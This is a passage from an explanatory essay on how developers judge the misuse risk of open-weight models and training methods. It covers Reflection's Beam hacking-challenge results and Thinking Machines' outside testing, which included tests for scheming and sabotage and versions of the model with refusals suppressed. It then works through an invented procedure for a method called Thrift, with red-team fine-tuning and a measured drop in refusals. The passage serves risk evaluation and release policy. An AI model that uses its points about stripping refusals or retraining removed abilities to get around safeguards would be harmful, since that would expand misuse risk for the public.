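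LEAD's developers warn that shorter answers can be harder for users to inspect. A before-and-after capability test would miss this side effect. The developers recommend keeping longer reasoning logs where people need to check the work. Shorter reasoning would also give a company less to examine when it monitors a model for signs of misuse.

### Two release decisions that rest on comparison

In November 2026 the AI company Reflection published the weights of Beam, its first open-weight model, under a license that permits nearly any use. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates its risk in offensive security as "Limited". A model gets this rating if it does not materially shift the balance between attack and defense, or materially expand threats, "relative to comparable open-weight models". To be rated "Critical", a model must make a decisive contribution to a severe attack,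 or to a broad weakening of defenses, that existing models could not have made. Existing models here include released open models and closed frontier models without strong safeguards.

The rating draws on 50 hacking-competition challenges from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. Irregular has not published them, so models can't have memorised the answers. Each model worked alone, with up to 1,000 commands per challenge, and succeeded only if it recovered the exact hidden string. The two strongest open models solved 31 challenges. Beam did better than every other Western open model but worse than the leading Chinese ones. It solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones. No model solved more than six of the 14 hard challenges, and Beam solved the second-highest number. It failed the single expert challenge.

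Irregular also ran its own evaluation. Beam succeeded in 43% to 60% of attempts at single-skill tasks, depending on the category, but completed none of the long scenarios from start to finish. Irregular concluded that Beam could give skilled operators limited help with narrow tasks but, in the form tested, did not materially change the threat.

These results support the claim that Beam is no better at attack than the best open models of its time. They are less convincing as an estimate of what someone could get Beam to do. Beam scored near the top on hard challenges but missed five easy ones, which is odd because most of the other models solved all or nearly all of the easy ones. Refusals or the test software may explain some of the failures. Reflection had not tuned its software for security work and accepts that better software could raise the score materially, though it doubts that this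 would change the overall conclusion.

The cyber assessment also does not describe any test of a copy of Beam trained further for cyberattacks, although Reflection offers Beam as a base for fine-tuning and worked with other companies to support reinforcement learning on it. OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss examined this kind of training, but its finding that security training added little may not hold for a model as new as Beam.

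Comparison has another drawback, as the biology assessment shows. Reflection ran a trial in which ten people worked with Beam and ten with Kimi K3, another open model. The Kimi group's average score was 6.6 and the Beam group's was 0.4, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero, and one person earned about 85% of the Kimi group's points. The company sensibly avoided reading much into the difference. But because every participant had an AI model, the trial couldn't measure how much either model helps. It could only suggest that Beam isn't obviously more dangerous than a model that is already public.

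Thinking Machines, the company of the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, reached a similar decision about its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small by a somewhat better route. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) concludes that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. Three kinds of evidence went into this:

- The company's own tests covered dangerous knowledge and its practical use, direct requests for harmful content, and harmful prompts in 17 languages that combined text, images and audio. Both models' results were in line with those of other open models.
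- Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI studied vulnerable users, FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous skills in weapons and security, and Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage.
- A fine-tuning study estimated the worst that someone could make of the models. According to NVIDIA, which also distributes Inkling, the safety tests included versions with suppressed refusals, to estimate what the model could do without its safeguards.

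Thinking Machines says it is "important but not sufficient" to find that a model stays behind the frontier of dangerous capability. It also asked whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio, its ease of customisation or its accessibility would make existing harmful capabilities easier to use.

This extra question is the most useful part of the two assessments for developers of a data-efficient method, because such a method is more likely to widen access than to raise the top score.

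Both companies assessed a model but not the methods used to train it. Reflection's report describes Beam's training at length. One stage was a four-week reinforcement learning run on about 10,500 chips, in which the model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks. Reflection also discloses that capabilities kept rising as it spent more computation on this stage, with no sign of levelling off. A competitor could learn from this without downloading Beam. The "Limited" rating doesn't cover what the same training methods would do for a stronger model, and no standard procedure requires the company to find out.

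### Releasing in stages

Withholding need not be permanent. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 language model because it feared misuse. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Murati worked at OpenAI at the time, and suggests that Thinking Machines may also decide case by case which models to release openly.

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, is the main recent example of giving defenders a head start. Anthropic wanted the selected organisations to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Zhang cites the restricted release as an example of a company keeping a model from the public because of its security capabilities. If Lambert is right that the open model GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview by the autumn, the head start lasted roughly half a year.

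Stages can also be very short. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced on 5 November that the model would first be available only through Tinker, the company's hosted service for running and fine-tuning models. The company planned to publish the weights the following week, after outside testing was complete. A week is long enough for testers to stop a bad release, but it gives defenders almost no time to use the model, since users take weeks just to install patches.

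A training method is harder to release in stages than a model. Anthropic can let a bank search its software for vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview without handing over the weights, and can end that access later. Once researchers have explained a method to fifty security teams, they can't withdraw it, and any of those teams can pass it on.

Hosted fine-tuning is a partial solution to this. Thinking Machines lists it among the intermediate stages of releasing a model, along with monitored access and the vetting of defenders, but it could work for a method too. The developers would train the model themselves on problems that users submit, then give those users access to it without revealing the procedure. They could refuse a set of exploit tasks from an unknown customer, though telling good customers from bad would still be difficult because defenders also build exploits. Hosting also takes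 money and staff that a university group rarely has. A group without them could instead give security teams early access to a model trained for defense and publish the method later.

### Taking out the dangerous part

Staging would matter less if developers could make a model generally capable without making it dangerous. One approach is to filter the most harmful material out of the training data. Thinking Machines is investigating whether filtering can reduce dangerous capabilities that depend on specialised knowledge, and describes this as an open research question.

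Filtering training data is more likely to work for knowledge than for skills. A model can't easily work out a fact about a particular pathogen from first principles, but it can build much of an attacker's skill from ordinary programming. Beam is a mild example. Reflection says it left out collections of exploits, malware source code and descriptions of attackers' working practices, yet Beam still beat every other Western open model on Irregular's challenges. There was no unfiltered copy for comparison, so the filter may have had some effect, but it clearly didn't prevent a fairly high level of skill. Similarly, Claude Opus 5 became far better at exploit development although Anthropic says it avoided security training.

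A filter has limits even for knowledge. Much of the gain in OpenAI's biology tests of gpt-oss came from teaching the model to use a web browser, and a model that can search may find what its developers removed. Someone can also train the missing material back in, and a data-efficient method would make that easier if most of the knowledge survived the filter. Developers could check for this by having a trusted tester measure how much extra data it takes to restore the ability.

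Developers can also choose training tasks that help defenders more than attackers. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in computing credits per project for research on open models, including research on whether fine-tuning can improve defensive skills while barely improving offensive ones. The company suspects that sorting reports, detecting intrusions and hardening systems mostly favour defenders, while exploiting flaws and evading detection favour attackers. Cisco's model for security analysts fits this idea, though its benchmarks didn't cover exploit development.

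A method's developers have some influence over misuse because they choose the examples that come with the code. Worked examples on sorting reports of security flaws would show that the method is useful in security without giving anyone a tested set of attack tasks, though a capable attacker could still supply their own.

### Keeping the method secret

Large developers already withhold methods. In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers.

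This reason is a serious one, because methods that speed up AI research can also bring dangerous capabilities forward. But a company with no interest in safety would also want to keep such evidence from its competitors, so the redaction is weak evidence of the company's motive. METR's arrangement was better than complete secrecy because it let an independent group see the evidence and publish its own conclusion, though other researchers can't check whether METR interpreted the evidence correctly. A university group has no equivalent reviewer.

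Secrecy hinders safety work. Some research on how models work, and on how to align them, needs direct access to the weights, according to Tse and colleagues. Repeating the training also requires the code and the data. Outsiders still can't tell whether Claude Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits came from general progress or from practice on security tasks, because its training is secret. Yong and Bach could find the loss of refusals in s1.1, and show how to avoid it, because its weights, recipe and data were all public. If every group had kept its methods private, people would have gone on using the weakened models without knowing why they had changed.

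University groups are unlikely to develop many methods that give a large advantage on harmful tasks and that nobody else is close to finding. For most methods from these groups, the better default seems to be to publish the method and take more care over releasing the checkpoint.

### A worked procedure for an imaginary method

The synthesis below draws on the guidance and decisions above, but none of those sources proposes all of it. Every number about the method is invented.

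Suppose a university group develops Thrift, a method for picking training problems. Thrift raises a 32-billion-parameter open model's mathematics score as much with 400 problems as the best existing method does with 4,000, and uses less computing time. The group wants to publish a paper, the code, the 400 problems and the trained checkpoint.

Before running any tests, Thrift's developers write down whom they are worried about. Zhang proposes describing such people by their technical sophistication, knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The developers describe a team of five good programmers with some security experience, eight rented chips, $20,000 and three months. They also write down which results would change the release. Zhang compares such advance commitments to the analysis plan of a medical trial, which stops researchers from deciding what counts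 as success after seeing the data.

The group then needs two baselines. It compares the method with the best existing method, using the same starting model, problems and budget, and the checkpoint with the strongest model that anyone can download.

Researchers have a reason to pick a weak baseline when they report benefits and a strong one when they discuss risks. The measured saving also varies by model. HIVE's saving over GRESO was about 25% on a 7-billion-parameter model, but Wu and colleagues report only 5 to 11% on four smaller ones. Thrift's developers should use the same baseline in both parts of the paper and measure the saving on more than one model.

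An outside security laboratory runs the attack tests, because it has suitable tasks and a safe place to run them. It tests the models with their refusals out of the way. It also trains copies on security problems with both methods, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss, but keeps those copies private. The results are as follows:

| Test | Starting model | Best existing method | Thrift |
|---|---|---|---|
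| General score on broad benchmarks | 50 | 54 | 54 |
| Harmful requests refused | 95% | 91% | 78% |
| Security tasks solved after mathematics training | 20% | 23% | 23% |
| Security tasks solved after security training | 20% | 26% | 27% |
| Security problems needed to reach 26% | – | 2,000 | 500 |
| Chip-hours needed to reach 26% | – | 900 | 650 |

After mathematics training, both methods leave the model equally good at security tasks, so there is no sign that Thrift's general gains carry over more than usual. After security training, Thrift is one point ahead. The group had decided in advance that it would delay publication unless it could rule out an advantage of more than five points. With success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and $n$ independent attempts per model, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about

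$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

With 300 attempts per model, the margin is seven points, so the true advantage could be as large as eight. The test is therefore too small to show whether Thrift passes. If the laboratory makes 1,000 attempts with each model and the rates stay the same, the margin falls to 3.9 points. The advantage could then be at most about 4.9 points, and Thrift narrowly passes.

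The drop in refusals is a clearer problem. The Thrift model refuses harmful requests at a rate 13 points lower than a model with the same general score, so the drop adds misuse risk beyond general capability gains. The group adds safety examples to the training data and trains the model again. If the refusal rate returns to about 91% and the model still answers harmless questions, the group replaces the original checkpoint with the repaired one.

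The safety examples should also go into the code's default settings. Most people who use Thrift will mean no harm and won't change the defaults, so their models will keep more of their refusals too. This is one of the few safeguards that developers can release with a method, though it won't stop an attacker, who can delete the examples. The group should also check refusals after every later stage of training. When Reflection combined its safety-trained model with its reasoning model, refusals of harmful requests fell by a relative 4.4%, although the company had designed the process to preserve them.

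The last two rows of the table concern access. In security, the fourfold saving in problems matters little, and a 28% saving in chip-hours would give only a few more groups access. The saving in problems could matter more in biology, but the developers can't test that responsibly by themselves, so they ask a biosecurity organisation to check whether the saving holds on harmless laboratory questions.

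Other results would have led to other releases:

| Result | Change to the release |
|---|---|
| Safety examples don't restore the refusals | Publish the paper and code, and host the checkpoint or keep it private |
| The checkpoint beats every downloadable model at attack tasks | Give vetted defenders hosted access first, and don't publish the weights yet |
| Thrift's advantage after security training could exceed five points | Delay the paper and code, and seek outside review |
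| Thrift adds much more when combined with another public method | Repeat the tests on the combination and judge that result |
| Thrift greatly reduces the expert data needed in biology | Hold the code until biosecurity specialists have advised |

A delay in release needs an end date and a purpose, such as giving defenders time to use the method or letting a reviewer finish. If another group publishes an equivalent method in the meantime, most of the reason for waiting is gone.

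Passing these tests doesn't prove that Thrift is safe. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons that existing tests can show an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Thrift's impact statement should therefore name the models, tasks and budget the group used, and give the result with its margin of error.

The full procedure would be excessive for most papers. Developers working with a small, weak model could skip the attack tests, check refusals before and after training, and report how much less data and computation the method needs than the best alternative. The attack tests make sense when the checkpoint is close in capability to the best open models, when the method reduces data or computation needs several-fold, or when the developers have already seen it work on security or biology tasks.
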